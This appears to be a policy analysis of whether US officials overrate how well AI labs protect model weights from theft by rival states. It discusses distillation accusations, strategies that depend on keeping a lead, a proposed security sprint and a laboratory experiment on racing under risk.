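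On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American AI models. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, the companies had sent millions of requests to these models since late 2024, spreading them across accounts, proxies and resellers to avoid detection. Moonshot alone allegedly distilled 18 models, including Fable 5. The agencies called distillation "the core" of the companies' development strategy and thought Beijing tacitly encouraged it without directing it. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) adds that the Chinese government was probably aware of the practice.

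The advisory shows alarm about how long America's lead will last, but it concerns what customers can learn from a model's answers. A company with a stolen copy of Fable 5 would have little need to question the model through disguised accounts, so the advisory is weak evidence that these companies did not have the weights. It provides almost no evidence about whether Chinese intelligence agencies had them, since those agencies might keep a stolen model from Chinese companies.

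Officials who believe that China keeps up through distillation may become complacent, thinking the lead is safe once developers block distillation. But Anthropic has warned that blocking it makes theft more attractive.

Later in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep the new models GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 from Britain's AI Security Institute until American authorities had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

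This request also shows alarm, this time about what the models could do to American computers. The officials seem to have assumed that no hostile state already had the models, since keeping them from an ally would otherwise achieve little, but they needn't have been sure of that. If they thought a theft was possible, they had even more reason to repair American systems quickly. They may have overrated the benefit of making the British wait, especially since the companies had already launched the models on 22 September, but that doesn't show that they overrated the security of the weights.

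In public, officials have sounded more alarmed than confident, but mainly about distillation, jailbreaks and hacking. They have said much less about the theft of weights. They may think the weights are safe, discuss the danger only in classified meetings, or have given it little thought.

### Three strategies if theft is only delayed

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for securing the weights and using America's lead. He thought American labs were badly unprepared for Chinese espionage and wanted them to lock down their weights and research secrets at once. He expected the US government to eventually run the most important AI work in highly secure facilities. He also thought a clear lead would let the country slow down if safety work needed more time.

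Aschenbrenner was most worried about a theft at the stage when AI can first do AI research by itself. The thief could then speed up its own research in the same way, and the lead would disappear when it mattered most. He expected that stage to produce about a decade of progress in a year or less, so defences that only delayed a theft might be enough if they held for that year.

In the toy model, the better security leaves an 18% chance of theft within the year if a rival state makes four attempts. But a rival would surely try hardest during this period, and 12 attempts would raise the chance to 45%. Officials following this strategy would need defences close to SL5, or at least a good chance of noticing a theft before they had used up the lead. False confidence would damage this strategy more than the other two discussed here.

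Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely much less on a secure lead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that a state would sabotage a rival's attempt to gain a decisive advantage through AI, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by attacking data centres. Each side would hold back because it expects the other to sabotage such an attempt. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They also want to protect weights, largely to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

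Partial security suits this strategy fairly well. Defences that stop criminals would prevent much of the spread that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear. Deterrence also requires each state to see roughly what the other is building, so a perfectly hidden project could frighten a rival into attacking early. But a spy with enough access to watch a project may also have enough access to copy the model. Once a state is running a stolen copy in several places, sabotaging one data centre no longer deprives it of the model. If partial security only delays theft, the deterrent would therefore hold until the theft and then weaken.

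Nevo acknowledges that if national security depended tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the United States would still be years from being able to do it. He expects market competition to make this worse, because a company bears only part of the harm from a security breach and falls behind if it spends heavily on security while its rivals don't.

He proposes a national sprint of two to three years, led by the White House, to develop the technology for SL5. The government would first build small pilot data centres that could run models but not train them from scratch. In an emergency, these could also protect a model that turned out to be critical. Full-scale facilities would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would attack important AI systems every three months to test them, using unknown flaws, physical break-ins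 and insiders' passwords.

Nevo calls this "optionality" because the country could move to SL5 quickly but wouldn't have to yet, so the programme need not slow AI development. Even with the better security in the toy model, a rival has a 39% chance of stealing some model during a two-and-a-half-year sprint. The proposal still makes sense because the stolen model would date from the sprint, and the new defences would protect later, more dangerous models.

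The danger is that officials treat the option of SL5 security as if it were protection. A government that has paid for SL5 technology may feel free to support riskier models while those models remain in ordinary data centres. The quarterly attacks would help prevent this mistake, provided the people making decisions about the race see the results and not just the total spent on the sprint.

### An AI race in the laboratory

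*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports a test by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han of how people behave in a race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 people in 172 pairs.

Each player ran an imaginary company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step. Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and earned 1.4 points more, whatever the opponent did. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, but a winner who had played Unsafe might lose everything. The chance of losing everything was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 60% maximum, for example, a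 winner who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Both predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. Players chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. Further analysis showed that players were responding to each other, with a player's odds of choosing Unsafe roughly doubling if the opponent had just chosen it.

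Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is fragile, since it was just statistically significant in one full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another that left out the player's opening move (p = 0.113). The estimated effect was reversed for players who had just chosen Unsafe, who were slightly more likely to choose it again the further ahead they were. Overall, winners had played Unsafe more often than losers, partly because Unsafe development is faster.

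Careful leaders in this game took less risk when their lead was larger, and the pressure to take risks fell mainly on the players trying to catch up. If leaders simply compensated for feeling safe, those with the biggest lead should have taken the most risk, since they had the most room for it. If countries behave like these players, American security that preserves a lead might make China, rather than the United States, less careful. An analyst who looked only at American behaviour would miss this offset to the benefits of security.

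But being ahead in the game isn't the same as being protected from theft, because nobody could steal anything and a lead never disappeared overnight. Comparing the groups with different maximum risks is a closer test of risk compensation, and it did show some. Players with a 10% maximum chose Unsafe more often than those with 60% or 90%, by about a third of a standard deviation. (A caption in the paper states the reverse, apparently by mistake.) The 10% group's extra risk-taking could not have come close to cancelling the lower risk, because players in the other groups were already choosing Unsafe often. Fernández Domingos and Han also added the 10% group after seeing the first results, so it may have differed from the others in ways besides the maximum risk.

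The game leaves out most of what makes the officials' decision hard. Players risked only their own winnings, while officials also risk other people's safety. Each player could see exactly how far ahead the opponent was, but officials may not know that a rival already has their best model. The players were also strangers who played about nine rounds, with no intelligence agencies to advise them and no way to negotiate an agreement.

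### Can false confidence explain any decision?

No US policy decision on the public record can yet be traced to false confidence in lab security. The most plausible candidate is the Trump administration's withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Framework, a January 2025 rule that would have limited access to advanced chips worldwide and put export controls on the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. Officials who trusted developers' security might well think controls on weights unnecessary, and worry less about putting American models in foreign data centres.

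However, there is a simpler explanation. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) notes that the framework had caused a backlash among allies and that the new administration wanted to spread American technology abroad. Officials could want to do this even if they thought the weights were poorly protected, because a country that doesn't buy American AI may buy Chinese AI instead.

The preference for voluntary agreements has a similar explanation. The administration has repeatedly said that burdensome rules would hold the industry back, and officials who believe this would oppose strict rules even if they did not trust the industry's security.

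The lack of a clear case is only modest evidence that false confidence hasn't mattered, since so much of the relevant policy is secret. RUSI reports that even the threshold that decides which models the government previews is classified. Several kinds of record would help to settle the question:

- **Forecasts of the lead.** An official estimate of how long America will stay ahead should give separate chances that a rival builds an equivalent model and that it steals one. If it leaves out theft, or puts the chance far below what security tests suggest, officials were overconfident. Historians can judge the CIA's confidence about the Soviet bomb because it wrote down dated forecasts.
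- **Advice before a decision.** A memo recommending faster development, or arguing against an agreement with China, might give the security of the weights as a reason. Earlier drafts would help to show whether this reason changed anyone's mind or was added to support a decision already made.
- **The security reports officials had read.** If they had seen a report that state hackers could take the weights and went ahead anyway, the problem was not a false belief.

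Officials' response to bad news would reveal the most about whether their decisions depend on confidence in lab security. Reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or below SL3 became public on 4 December 2026, a day after the government and the companies had agreed on their audit deadlines. If officials had been relying on stronger security, they should now expect a shorter lead, demand better protection or reconsider how fast they want companies to move. If they change nothing, they may already have known about the weaknesses, or their policy may never have depended on the weights being safe. To help distinguish these cases, Congress could ask the intelligence agencies for a yearly estimate of the chance that a foreign state steals each leading developer's best model, and compare it with the lead that officials assume in their plans.
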